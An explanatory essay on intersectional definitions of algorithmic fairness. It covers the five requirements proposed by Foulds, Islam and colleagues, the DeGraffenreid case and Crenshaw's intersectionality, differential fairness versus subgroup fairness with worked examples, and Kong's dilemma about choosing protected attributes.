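# Requirements for an intersectional definition of fairness: covering every group, protecting minorities and correcting structural disparities

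## The problem and the five requirements

An intersectional definition of fairness is a standard for judging decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, by how they affect people who belong to several protected groups at once. Black women are the usual example. Machine learning researchers took up the idea because software now makes or informs many such decisions, and because common fairness tests compare women with men, and Black people with white people, without looking at Black women separately. Foulds and Pan (2018) proposed one such definition in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. Over the next five years, they and their co-authors turned the reasoning behind it into five requirements that any intersectional definition should meet.

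Laws or policies aim to prevent unfair treatment based on *protected attributes*, which are characteristics such as sex, race or disability. People who share one value of one attribute, such as women, form a *single-attribute group*. People who share a value on each of several attributes form an *intersectional group*. For example, sex and race, with two values each, give four intersectional groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. An *outcome rate* is the share of a group that receives a given decision. If 100 women apply for a job and the employer hires 30, the women's outcome rate for hiring is 30%.

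### Four ways to compare groups

Most statistical tests of fairness follow the same procedure. The tester chooses a list of groups, calculates a number for each group, and checks whether the numbers are close enough. The tests differ in which number they use.

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, uses the outcome rate:

$$P(\text{hired} \mid \text{women}) = P(\text{hired} \mid \text{men}).$$

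An employer who hires 30 of 100 women and 60 of 200 men satisfies it, since both rates are 30%.

*Error-rate parity* requires a system to make mistakes at the same rate for each group. If another employer rejects 10 of its 50 qualified female applicants, the false rejection rate among qualified women is 20%, and parity requires the same rate among qualified men. This standard rewards accuracy for everyone, not only for the majority. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Fairness*, nonetheless call it relatively weak from a civil rights perspective, because equal error rates do not guarantee that jobs or loans are distributed equitably.

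*Calibration* applies to scores, not yes-or-no decisions. Of the applicants a lender's system gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% should repay, and the fairness standard requires this within each group. Calibration and error-rate parity are typically incompatible, as Islam and colleagues note from earlier theoretical work, so a tester who wants both will usually have to choose between them.

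The *four-fifths rule*, or 80% rule, is a US federal guideline for spotting unintentional discrimination. It treats the following as evidence of adverse impact:

$$\frac{P(\text{hired} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{hired} \mid \text{group with the highest rate})} < 0.8.$$

If an employer hires 30% of female applicants and 50% of male applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is too low to pass. If it hired 45% of the women instead, the ratio would be 0.9, which passes.

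Someone must list the groups before running any of these tests, and the formulas don't determine whether that list includes Black women.

### Equal rates for each sex and each race, and zero for Black women

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a small example of what can go wrong. Take a population in which sex and race each have two values, evenly split and independent of each other, and a system that accepts a person if and only if that person is a Black man or a white woman. With 400 applicants, 100 in each intersectional group, the acceptances come out like this:

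| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Someone who checks sex finds 50% against 50%. Someone who checks race finds the same. Demographic parity holds perfectly on both attributes, and the four-fifths ratio is 1 each time, the best possible value. Yet the system rejects every Black woman. (It rejects every white man as well, a detail that turns out to matter for the law.)

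Switching to error rates doesn't help. Suppose half of each intersectional group is qualified, so that qualification is unrelated to sex or race. The system then rejects all 50 qualified Black women and none of the 50 qualified white women, which gives women as a whole a false rejection rate of 50%. The rate is also 50% for men, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so error rates, like acceptance rates, are equal across sexes and across races.

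Single-attribute checks can pass even when the four groups have very different acceptance rates. Let $a$ be the acceptance rate of Black men, and suppose the four groups are of equal size. The rate for Black people is then the average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so for it to be 50%, Black women must have a rate of $1-a$. By the same reasoning about men, white men must also have a rate of $1-a$, so white women must have a rate of $a$. Nothing restricts $a$ itself. All four groups do equally well when $a$ is 0.5, and the example in the table has $a$ equal to 1, but the rates by sex and by race are 50% in both cases and for every value in between.

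Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though they use the term for inadvertent cases as well. In their experiments, standard machine learning methods applied to real datasets produced similar violations on subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises experiments from 2019 in which common fairness algorithms frequently met their targets for single attributes but still left substantial violations for intersectional groups. These algorithms included reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, and post-processing, which adjusts a system's decisions after training.

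### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors and the idea of intersectionality

American courts faced a version of this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. The Eighth Circuit's appeal judgment in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) gives the hiring figures for a General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis. Before 1970, the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Some women worked in production, making seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but none of them was Black. The company hired 6 Black women for production jobs in 1970 and 11 more in 1971, then none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By the end of 1973, it had 155 Black women in a workforce of about 8,500, or under 2%, while Black women made up nearly 22% of the metropolitan area's population, according to statistics before the court.

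In the recession that followed, General Motors cut the plant from 8,561 workers to 6,378 in January 1974 under a "last hired, first fired" rule that laid off everyone hired after 24 May 1968. About a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs, including all the Black women in production. Emma DeGraffenreid and four others sued as Black women under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute against employment discrimination. They argued that the seniority system perpetuated the company's past exclusion of Black women.

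Wangelin (1976), in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, ruled against the plaintiffs in federal district court without a trial. The judge held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two, which would amount to a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the law had not intended. The judge dismissed the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women before the Act took effect, though these women were white. The judge also worried that such claims might lead to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

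The judge, however, considered the race claim viable and wanted to join it to another race discrimination suit already pending against the company. The plaintiffs resisted because their claim was not purely about race. The case therefore matches the two-by-two example only on sex. A test for sex discrimination missed the exclusion of Black women because white women had jobs at the company, but the court never found that Black workers in general had fared well. A year later, the Eighth Circuit declined to "subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds and reversed the rest.

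The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this case famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She used it to criticize the "single-axis framework", her term for treating discrimination as something that happens along one category at a time. She argued that this framework makes white women's experience the standard for sex discrimination and Black men's the standard for race discrimination, and that the law then protects Black women only as far as their experience coincides with one or the other.

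In a footnote relevant to the white men in the example above, Crenshaw says that a white man who alleges reverse discrimination also makes a compound claim. He can't prove race discrimination if white women do well, and he can't prove sex discrimination if Black men do well. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had turned a white man away for combining categories. If she is right, courts never applied the objection to "permutation and combination" evenly.

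In her other cases, the courts made the opposite mistake and refused to let Black women represent anyone but Black women. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women held at most 2.2% of the company's first-level supervisory posts and none of the jobs in its top five labour grades. The courts refused to let her represent women in general because she had complained of discrimination against her as a Black woman. She was left with statistics on Black women alone, who were so few that promoting just two to supervisory jobs would have brought their number up to the expected level. The court would not find a discriminatory effect on so little evidence. In *Payne v. Travenol*, Black women proved extensive race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant and won back pay, but Black men got nothing from the judgment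 because the courts had barred the women from representing them.

Crenshaw saw that she might seem inconsistent, since she objected both when courts treated Black women as the same as other groups and when courts treated them as different. She answered with an analogy to traffic at a crossroads, where a person may be injured by a car from any direction, or by cars from several directions at once. Similarly, Black women may suffer discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, or in both ways together. Sometimes they suffer it specifically as Black women, in a way that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". She named this idea *intersectionality*.

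*Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of intersectionality to Black women's activism long before the term appeared in 1989, and Crenshaw herself goes back to Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech at a women's rights conference in Ohio.

A good measure of fairness has to address the problems in both cases. *DeGraffenreid* shows the need for a comparison that picks out Black women. *Moore* shows how limiting a plaintiff to that comparison harms her, because unfairness to women in general is also unfairness to her, and the larger group often provides better evidence.

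### What the five requirements demand

Islam and colleagues give the list in its latest form. An intersectional definition of fairness should meet these requirements:

- **A.** It considers several protected attributes.
- **B.** It protects every combination of their values, for example Black women.
- **C.** It still protects each value of each attribute alone, for example women.
- **D.** It protects minority groups, whom discrimination in society particularly affects.
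- **E.** It makes a system rectify, and not codify, systematic differences between protected groups, on the assumption that structural oppression produced those differences.

Requirement A rests on the basic premise of intersectional theory that racism, sexism and other systems of disadvantage interlock, so examining one attribute at a time misses part of their effect. As worded, though, A is weak, because an auditor can meet it by checking sex and race separately. The system that rejects every Black woman would pass both checks.

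Requirement B catches that system. Islam and colleagues support it with the observation that gave rise to intersectionality, that sexism and racism together harm Black women more than the sum of their separate effects. The requirement covers every intersectional group, including white men, not only historically disadvantaged ones.

Foulds and Pan argue for C on the grounds that people who care about B would want it anyway. Someone who wants equity between Black women and white men would typically also want women to do as well as men overall, and each race to do as well as the others. *Moore* gives a more practical reason.

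Requirement D responds to some existing measures that give small groups little weight. The measure that Kearns and colleagues propose, for instance, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so severe treatment of a very small group may hardly affect the result. Islam and colleagues object that intersectional thought gives special importance to exactly the groups that this weighting discounts. The word "minority" has two meanings here, since the stated reason for D concerns groups that suffer discrimination and the objection to the weighting concerns small groups. These often coincide, but women are not a small group, and a small group may be privileged.

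Requirement E is the most contentious. It opposes *infra-marginality*, the principle that one should account for group differences in risk or merit before calling a gap in outcomes biased. For example, if one group of borrowers defaults more often, a defender of this principle would let the lender apply the same risk threshold to everyone and accept the unequal approval rates that result. Islam and colleagues reply that differences in risk and merit often result from unfair arrangements, such as mass incarceration or poverty passed down through generations. Such a difference, which no single decision-maker created, is a *structural disparity*.

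Their main example is university admissions. Suppose a university trains a system to predict applicants' grades from past students' records. Those records reflect chronic stress, unequal access to health care, bullying and the strain of expecting prejudice, which fall more heavily on some groups, and often most heavily on people who belong to several of them. Accurate predictions will reflect these burdens too, so an admissions office that simply follows the predictions will perpetuate the disadvantage. Because accurate predictions can lead to unfair decisions, Islam and colleagues separate the statistical problem of predicting well from the economic problem of deciding who gets what.

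The step from there to equal outcome rates requires one more premise, which they state openly, that people's potential does not differ substantially between protected groups. If that is true, a fair world would typically produce parity between the groups. They allow for exceptions where a legitimate factor separates the groups, such as which department students choose to apply to. Someone who rejects the premise about potential, or who thinks an employer or a university is the wrong institution to correct structural disparities, has no reason to accept E but could consistently accept A to D.

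### How the wording changed, and what it leaves to judgment

The list of five requirements grew from three bullet points in Foulds and Pan's 2018 draft. The first was that several attributes should be considered "simultaneously". The second combined what are now B and C, and the third was an early form of E. None of the three was about minorities.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, a short 2020 conference paper by Foulds, Islam and colleagues, kept the draft's title but dropped the list of requirements. It makes the case in running prose, adds an explicit complaint that weighting groups by size fails to protect minorities, and refers readers to a full version online for proofs and further results. The full version, which grew out of the draft by Foulds and Pan, lists the five requirements as A to E. Islam and colleagues repeated them in the journal *Entropy* in 2023 with very light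 edits. They removed "often" from the claim in D that discrimination particularly affects minority groups, added a citation for that claim, and reworded the opening of C without changing the requirement.

The larger changes are between the first draft and the last version, and two of them affect the meaning. Requirement A lost the word "simultaneously", which is why it now requires so little by itself. In 2018, requirement E concerned systematic differences "in the behavior of the algorithm, due to structural oppression". By 2023, it concerned differences "between the protected groups, assumed to be due to structural oppression". The later wording covers the condition of the groups themselves, not just the behavior of the software. It also openly presents the cause of the differences as an assumption, where the draft had presented it as a fact.

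The five requirements "do not uniquely specify a fairness definition", Islam and colleagues write. They are guidelines, and choosing a suitable measure for a particular task also involves legal, political and contextual considerations. Islam and colleagues note that removing the multiplication by group size from the measure of Kearns and colleagues would produce a definition that meets the requirements by comparing each group's rate with the population average. Their own measure, differential fairness, meets them by bounding the ratio between any two groups' rates.

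In the 2018 draft, Foulds and Pan were even more open about politics, writing that whether fairness in a given setting should accommodate the differences between groups or counteract them "may involve a political judgment". This is in slight tension with requirement E, which favors counteracting them. The two are consistent if one reads the list as describing what makes a definition *intersectional*, for use where someone has already decided that an intersectional standard is the right one.

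## Covering every combination of attributes and each attribute alone

Requirements A, B and C concern which groups a fairness test compares. To meet them, an auditor chooses a list of protected attributes, compares people across every combination of their values, and makes sure that broader groups, such as women, are also protected. With the right measure, the second task also accomplishes the third, because a limit on the gaps between combinations also limits the gaps between broader groups. Choosing the list is harder, and the philosopher Youjin Kong argues that nobody can do it without either splitting people into ever smaller groups or picking the groups arbitrarily.

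### Counting the groups

Suppose an auditor lists $p$ attributes with $K$ values each. A *full combination* fixes a value for every attribute, so there are $K^p$ of them. Sex, race and disability, with two values each, give $2^3 = 8$ full combinations, such as Black women with a disability.

A *partial combination* leaves at least one attribute open. "Women" is one, and so is "Black women", whether disabled or not. To count all the groups, full and partial, choose $j$ of the $p$ attributes and then a value for each of them, and add up the results for every $j$:

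$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \binom{p}{j} K^j = (K+1)^p - 1.$$

The shorter form on the right follows from treating "any" as an extra value of each attribute. Subtracting 1 removes the case where every attribute is "any", which is the whole population.

| Attributes with two values each | Full combinations | Full and partial combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 |
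| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 206 trillion |

Islam and colleagues expect most applications to involve between 4 and 32 intersectional groups. The upper figure assumes only two values for each of the five attributes in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (race, color, religion, sex and national origin). If race and religion had five values each, national origin ten, and color and sex two each, there would be 1,000 full combinations.

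Researchers often limit the number of groups by merging attribute values. Islam and colleagues did this with the COMPAS dataset, which holds records on about 7,200 people from a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They moved the few people recorded as Asian or Native American into the category "other", so a test on the merged data can't detect unfairness to Native American defendants in particular.

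### Differential fairness

*Differential fairness*, the measure that Foulds, Islam and colleagues propose, starts from the ratio in the four-fifths rule. It applies this ratio to every pair of intersectional groups and to every outcome, so refusals count as well as acceptances. Instead of a fixed pass mark, it gives a number, $\epsilon$ (epsilon). A system $M$ is $\epsilon$-differentially fair if

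$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(M(x)=y \mid s_i, \theta)}{P(M(x)=y \mid s_j, \theta)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

for every outcome $y$ and every two groups $s_i$ and $s_j$ that have any members. Here $x$ is a person's data, and $\theta$ is a probability distribution describing the people the system deals with. The condition has to hold for every distribution in a set that the auditor considers plausible. In the simplest case, the auditor has one dataset and uses the rates observed in it.

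Each outcome has a ratio of the highest group's rate to the lowest group's rate. The smallest $\epsilon$ that works is the natural logarithm of the largest of these ratios. If all groups have equal rates, $\epsilon$ is 0. An $\epsilon$ of 0.693 means that one group is twice as likely as another to get some outcome, and 1.099 means three times as likely. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to $\ln(1/0.8) = 0.223$, though the rule applies only to the favorable outcome.

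In an example from Foulds and colleagues, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 10 in the first group and 12 in the second. The employer hires about 31% of the first group and 93% of the second, a ratio of 3. The rejection rates are 69% and 6.7%, a ratio of 10.35. The larger ratio determines the result, so $\epsilon = \ln 10.35 = 2.337$. The cut-off involves no randomness, and the probabilities are the shares of each group on either side of it.

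### Why a limit on combinations also protects single attributes

Foulds and colleagues prove that if a system is $\epsilon$-differentially fair on a set of attributes, it is also $\epsilon$-differentially fair on any smaller set taken from it, so requirement C follows from requirement B. For example, an auditor who limits the gaps between the four groups formed by sex and race also limits the gap between women and men and the gap between Black and white people.

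The proof rests on the fact that a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. For women,

$$P(\text{hired} \mid \text{women}) = P(\text{Black} \mid \text{women})\,P(\text{hired} \mid \text{Black women}) + P(\text{white} \mid \text{women})\,P(\text{hired} \mid \text{white women}).$$

An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it or lower than the lowest. The women's rate therefore lies somewhere between the highest and lowest rates among the four intersectional groups, and so does the men's. The ratio of one to the other can't exceed the ratio of the highest intersectional rate to the lowest, which is at most $e^\epsilon$. The same reasoning works for rejections and for any number of attributes. If $D$ stands for the attributes that the auditor keeps and $E$ for those that drop out, then

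$$P(y \mid D=s) = \sum_{e} P(y \mid D=s, E=e)\,P(E=e \mid D=s) \le \max_{e} P(y \mid D=s, E=e),$$

and the matching inequality holds for the minimum.

This argument holds for subgroups of any size. It also covers odd groupings, such as Black men and white women taken together, since their joint rate is an average too. But it covers only groups that the listed attributes can describe. If disability isn't on the list, a low $\epsilon$ for sex and race guarantees nothing about disabled women.

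The guarantee is also no stricter for women in general than for the smallest intersectional group. An auditor who tolerates an $\epsilon$ of 1 between combinations, perhaps because some have few members, guarantees only an $\epsilon$ of 1 between women and men. Anyone who wants a tighter limit for the larger groups has to test them separately.

The converse of the theorem is false, as the two-by-two example from Kearns and colleagues shows. There, $\epsilon$ is 0 for sex alone and for race alone, but infinite for the combinations, because Black men have an acceptance rate of 100% and Black women a rate of zero. If Black men and white women instead have a rate of $a$ and the other two groups a rate of $1-a$, the single-attribute values are still 0. The combined $\epsilon$ is then $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which is 0.41 when $a$ is 0.6 and 2.20 when $a$ is 0.9.

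Individual fairness, which compares individuals rather than group rates, can fail in a similar way. It requires a system to treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) points out that a system can be individually fair on each of two attributes but not on the pair. This can happen when small differences add up. If a test allows someone's score to change by up to 5 points, changing their sex might lower the score by 5 points and changing their race might lower it by another 5. Each change alone would pass, but both together would lower the score by 10 points and fail.

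### An admissions example

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the theorem with admissions to an imaginary university, using counts adapted from a medical study of kidney stone treatments.

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

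The next table compares the highest and lowest rates for each choice of attributes. The admission column gives the lowest admission rate divided by the highest, which is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. The refusal column gives the highest refusal rate divided by the lowest.

| Attributes | Admission ratio | Refusal ratio | $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.233 |
| Race | 0.82 | 2.38 | 0.867 |
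| Gender and race | 0.74 | 4.53 | 1.511 |

The university passes the four-fifths rule on gender alone and on race alone, but it fails the rule on the two combined, because the intersectional group with the lowest admission rate (gender B, race 2) has only 74% of the rate of the highest (gender A, race 1). As the theorem requires, neither single-attribute value of $\epsilon$ exceeds the combined value.

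Refusals determine $\epsilon$ in all three rows. The university refuses 25 of the 80 applicants in the lowest group, or 31%, but 6 of the 87 in the highest, or 7%. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 1.511, whereas admissions alone would give 0.303. Where most people succeed, modest differences in success rates correspond to large ratios between failure rates, so an auditor who reports $\epsilon$ should also report which outcome produced it.

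The table is also an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison reverses when groups are combined. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, but gender B has the higher rate overall. This happens because three-quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has lower rates, while most of gender B's belong to race 1. An auditor who looked only at gender would find a small gap that seemed to favor gender B. The theorem limits the size of the gap after an attribute is removed, but the gap can still change direction.

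### Testing what happens when an attribute drops out

*Subgroup fairness*, the measure from Kearns and colleagues that weights each group's gap by its share of the population, doesn't have this property. It reports $\gamma$ (gamma), the largest weighted gap from the population average. Suppose Black women and white women each make up a quarter of the population and have a rate 20 percentage points below average. Each group's weighted gap is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. The weighted gap for women as a whole is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$, so removing race from the list of attributes doubles the measured unfairness.

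Foulds and colleagues checked whether this happens in real data. They calculated both measures on COMPAS and on Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census that records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset and attributes | $\epsilon$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: race | 0.1003 | 0.0070 |
| COMPAS: gender | 0.9255 | 0.0656 |
| COMPAS: race and gender | 1.3156 | 0.0604 |
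| Adult: nationality | 0.2177 | 0.0045 |
| Adult: race | 0.9188 | 0.0128 |
| Adult: gender | 1.0266 | 0.0434 |
| Adult: gender and nationality | 1.1511 | 0.0431 |
| Adult: race and nationality | 1.1534 | 0.0163 |
| Adult: race and gender | 1.7511 | 0.0451 |
| Adult: all three | 1.9751 | 0.0455 |

In every case, $\epsilon$ falls when an attribute is removed, and it can never rise. $\gamma$ rises in two cases, from 0.0604 for race and gender to 0.0656 for gender alone on COMPAS, and from 0.0431 for gender and nationality to 0.0434 for gender alone on Adult. These increases are small, but they show that a system can meet a $\gamma$ limit on every full combination of attributes and still exceed it for women or men as a whole.

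Subgroup fairness can still meet requirements B and C if the auditor lists every partial combination as a separate group, which means 242 groups instead of 32 for five two-valued attributes, and 59,048 instead of 1,024 for ten. Differential fairness avoids this work because it doesn't multiply by group size, not because it uses ratios. If subgroup fairness dropped that multiplication too, women's gap from the population average would be an average of the gaps for Black women and white women, so it couldn't be larger than both.

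### What single-attribute results reveal about combinations

Organizations often publish results by sex and by race but not by both together. By the theorem, the combined $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the largest single-attribute $\epsilon$, so a high $\epsilon$ for either attribute is enough to show that the combinations are unequal. The combined $\epsilon$ can still be high when both single-attribute values are low.

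The admissions example gives an idea of how much less. Suppose the university published its admission totals by gender and by race, along with the number of applicants in each intersectional group. A reader could then work out only that it admitted between 19 and 61 of the 80 applicants of gender B and race 2, a rate of 24% to 76%. The true rate is 69%, but any rate in that range would be consistent with the same published totals and the same two passes under the four-fifths rule.

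Narrowing the range requires assumptions about how the attributes interact. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, show that the combined result can be calculated exactly from single-attribute results if the attributes are independent of one another, both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. Each attribute then multiplies a group's chances by its own factor. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the combined unfairness for each outcome is the sum of each attribute's largest gap, and $\epsilon$ is the largest of these sums.

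The two-by-two example meets the first condition but not the second. Sex and race are unrelated among all applicants, but among those accepted, every Black person is a man and every white person is a woman.

Molina and Loiseau say that their conditions almost never hold in practice. For yes-or-no decisions, both conditions can hold only if at most one of the attributes is related to the decision. Suppose the accepted pool has proportionally more men and more white people than the rejected pool. If sex and race are unrelated within each pool, then being male and being white are linked in the population as a whole, which breaks the first condition.

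The sum can still serve as an estimate, though it can be too high or too low. On Adult, the values of $\epsilon$ for race and gender add up to 1.95, while the measured combined value is 1.75. On COMPAS they add up to 1.03, and the measured value is 1.32. Molina and Loiseau tested a slightly refined version of the sum on the 1990 US census, with about 2.5 million records and a model that predicts poverty. They used twelve sets of eight attributes, chosen from a list that included sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. On average, the estimate was reasonably close to the true value. But it fails on artificial data in which each group's rate is random, because the differences cancel out when averaged by attribute and the sum comes out near zero. The estimate therefore works on the census only because disadvantages there mostly accumulate across attributes instead of cancelling.

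They also prove an upper limit that needs no independence, at the price of ignoring a fraction $\delta$ of comparisons between groups:

$$\epsilon_1 = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}} + \text{the sum}.$$

$s^*$ measures how far the data depart from the two conditions, and is zero when both hold. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the value in Molina and Loiseau's experiments, an $s^*$ of 0.1 adds about 0.9 to the limit and makes the permitted ratio between groups about 2.4 times larger. They acknowledge that their limits are loose and present them mainly to give insight into how the two kinds of fairness relate.

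A worse drawback of ignoring a fraction $\delta$ of comparisons is that groups that rarely receive a decision rarely enter the comparisons for it. The definition picks a decision at random, then picks two groups in proportion to their numbers among the people who received that decision. In the two-by-two example, the acceptance rates are 95% for Black men and white women, and 5% for Black women and white men. Only 9.5% of comparisons involve groups with different rates, so the system counts as perfectly fair when $\delta$ is 0.1.

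Their method for combining attributes is more useful to auditors. It starts by treating each attribute separately, then merges the pair that brings the data closest to independence, and keeps merging as long as every merged group has enough people. An auditor who can't examine eight attributes jointly might still be able to examine them in pairs or threes. As the dataset grows, the method merges more attributes, and its estimate approaches the true combined value. The method improved the estimates in their experiments.

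### Kong's dilemma

All of these methods require someone to first choose which attributes to include. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that there is no satisfactory way to make this choice.

Kong imagines a company whose hiring software has learned from 25 years of records to prefer white men to Asian women. The usual remedy is to require equal hiring rates across groups defined by race and gender. But the records might also lead the software to prefer Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities to Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from the West Coast. It is unclear whether the second group also deserves protection or its poor record is a coincidence. The same question arises for age, disability, first language and sexual orientation.

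One option is to protect every possible group, which means splitting groups until only individuals remain. The number of groups becomes unmanageable long before that, since 30 two-valued attributes give over a billion combinations, many with no members. Kong adds that equality between individuals would no longer have anything specific to do with women of color. It would also be unworkable in hiring, because a single applicant's hiring rate is either 0% or 100%. Equal rates would therefore mean hiring everyone or no one, unless the company drew lots.

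The other option is to protect only some groups. Kong argues that this brings back fairness gerrymandering, because a test that stops at race and gender is arbitrary to someone who faces discrimination over class or disability. Kearns and colleagues restrict their method to groups that are large and simple enough to describe, so that the statistics are reliable. Kong replies that a group may be small in the data because of the very oppression at issue. In *(Un)Fairness in AI*, a post on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), Kong considers splitting groups by disability only if disability makes a statistically meaningful difference to the outcome. This rule is easier to defend than one based on size, but it works only for attributes that someone has already recorded.

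Kong's example of an unrecorded attribute comes from Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and has written about going through airport body scanners. The operator must select "male" or "female", and either choice is likely to trigger a warning, because the scanner compares the passenger's body with a standard male or female shape. If the data has no nonbinary category, no test could find a higher false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers. Kong concludes that deciding which groups are relevant is a political question as well as a statistical one.

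**Two or three attributes already help.** Foulds and colleagues reply to the worry about numbers by distinguishing their aim from that of Kearns and colleagues, who want to protect every group that an adversary could target. Foulds and colleagues want only a more nuanced test than one attribute provides, and two or three attributes are enough for that. Their figures for the Adult dataset support this. With gender alone, $\epsilon$ corresponds to one group being 2.8 times as likely as another to have some outcome. The ratio rises to 5.8 when race is added and to 7.2 when nationality is added as well.

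This answers the first half of the dilemma, since we can learn something useful without splitting groups further. The theorem strengthens the reply because adding attributes never lowers $\epsilon$, so any unfairness found with a short list will remain with a longer one. However, a good score on a short list may worsen as attributes are added, and the reply is no basis for choosing one pair of attributes over another.

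**Law and local history can justify a list of attributes.** *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) recommends choosing attributes through knowledge of the context, supplemented by experiments. It notes that Crenshaw chose race and sex because she was studying how the laws on race discrimination and sex discrimination failed Black women. Applying this approach to Kong's example would mean investigating why Asian women were rarely promoted at the company, and whether anything comparable happened to the graduates of West Coast universities.

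Kong anticipates the suggestion that auditors should use legally protected attributes, and objects that the law can lag behind. The idea that people shouldn't face discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity is relatively recent in both US law and international human rights law. That is a good reason to treat the legal list as a minimum, but it doesn't show that every list is arbitrary. A choice can be political and open to dispute and still have good reasons behind it, and Islam and colleagues leave room for legal and political considerations. The second horn of Kong's dilemma does succeed against anyone who hopes to get the list from statistics alone.

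Experiments help less with this choice than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained five fairness algorithms and an ordinary neural network on 2018 census data from California. In training, they treated Asian people and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. Whichever grouping they used, they measured fairness across the finest groups. Training on the finest labels didn't always give the fairest results for those groups. When the task was to predict whether people had long commutes, an algorithm trained with two groups gave the best result.

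Wang and colleagues conclude that the list of groups used to train a system can be shorter than the list used to judge it. For judging, they recommend using the finest groups available and, with due regard for privacy, collecting more attributes where experts think some are missing. Collecting more attributes would help in Costanza-Chock's case if someone recognized that one was missing. In their own experiment, however, Wang and colleagues left out any Asian or Pacific Islander group with fewer than 300 people, the kind of cut-off Kong criticizes.

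**A computer can search the groups without listing them all.** *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) treats finding the combination of attribute values with the largest subgroup unfairness as an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. The solver can rule out many combinations at once. On samples of 50,000 people, it found the worst combination and proved that no other was worse. When it searched the broader class of groups that the existing tool of Kearns and colleagues uses, it found groups with notably greater unfairness than that tool did. A system could therefore pass an audit with the older tool and still exceed the limit on unfairness.

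The same search can be used to train a fair system. The computer finds a candidate system, searches for the group that it treats worst, and adds a constraint to protect that group if the unfairness exceeds the limit. It then repeats the process. One of the datasets has 12 attributes and 56,008,799 full and partial combinations, yet training never needed more than 47 constraints on any of the five datasets. The loss of accuracy was modest. On new data, unfairness was slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

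This largely answers Kong's point that checking so many groups is computationally impractical. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that the search has limits. Some groups have too few members for a reliable result, and the method can't handle measures based on ratios, such as differential fairness. It uses subgroup fairness, which gives small groups less weight, so the worst group it finds may not be the one with the lowest rate. The search also covers only combinations of the 12 attributes in the data, and it couldn't find nonbinary people in a dataset that records everyone as male or female.

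## Giving small groups the same standard as large ones

Under requirement D, an intersectional definition of fairness must protect minority groups. Foulds and colleagues argue that subgroup fairness can meet the other four requirements but fails this one, because it weights groups by size. As a result, rejecting nearly everyone in a very small group can count as less unfair than treating men and women slightly differently. But Kearns and colleagues had a statistical reason for the weighting, which still holds for audits that cover thousands of groups.

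### What subgroup fairness measures

Kearns and colleagues start with a list of groups. A system satisfies subgroup fairness at level $\gamma$ if, for every group $g$ on the list,

$$P(g)\times\bigl|P(\text{accepted})-P(\text{accepted}\mid g)\bigr|\le\gamma.$$

The first factor is the group's share of the population, and the second is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. A parallel definition compares false positive rates instead.

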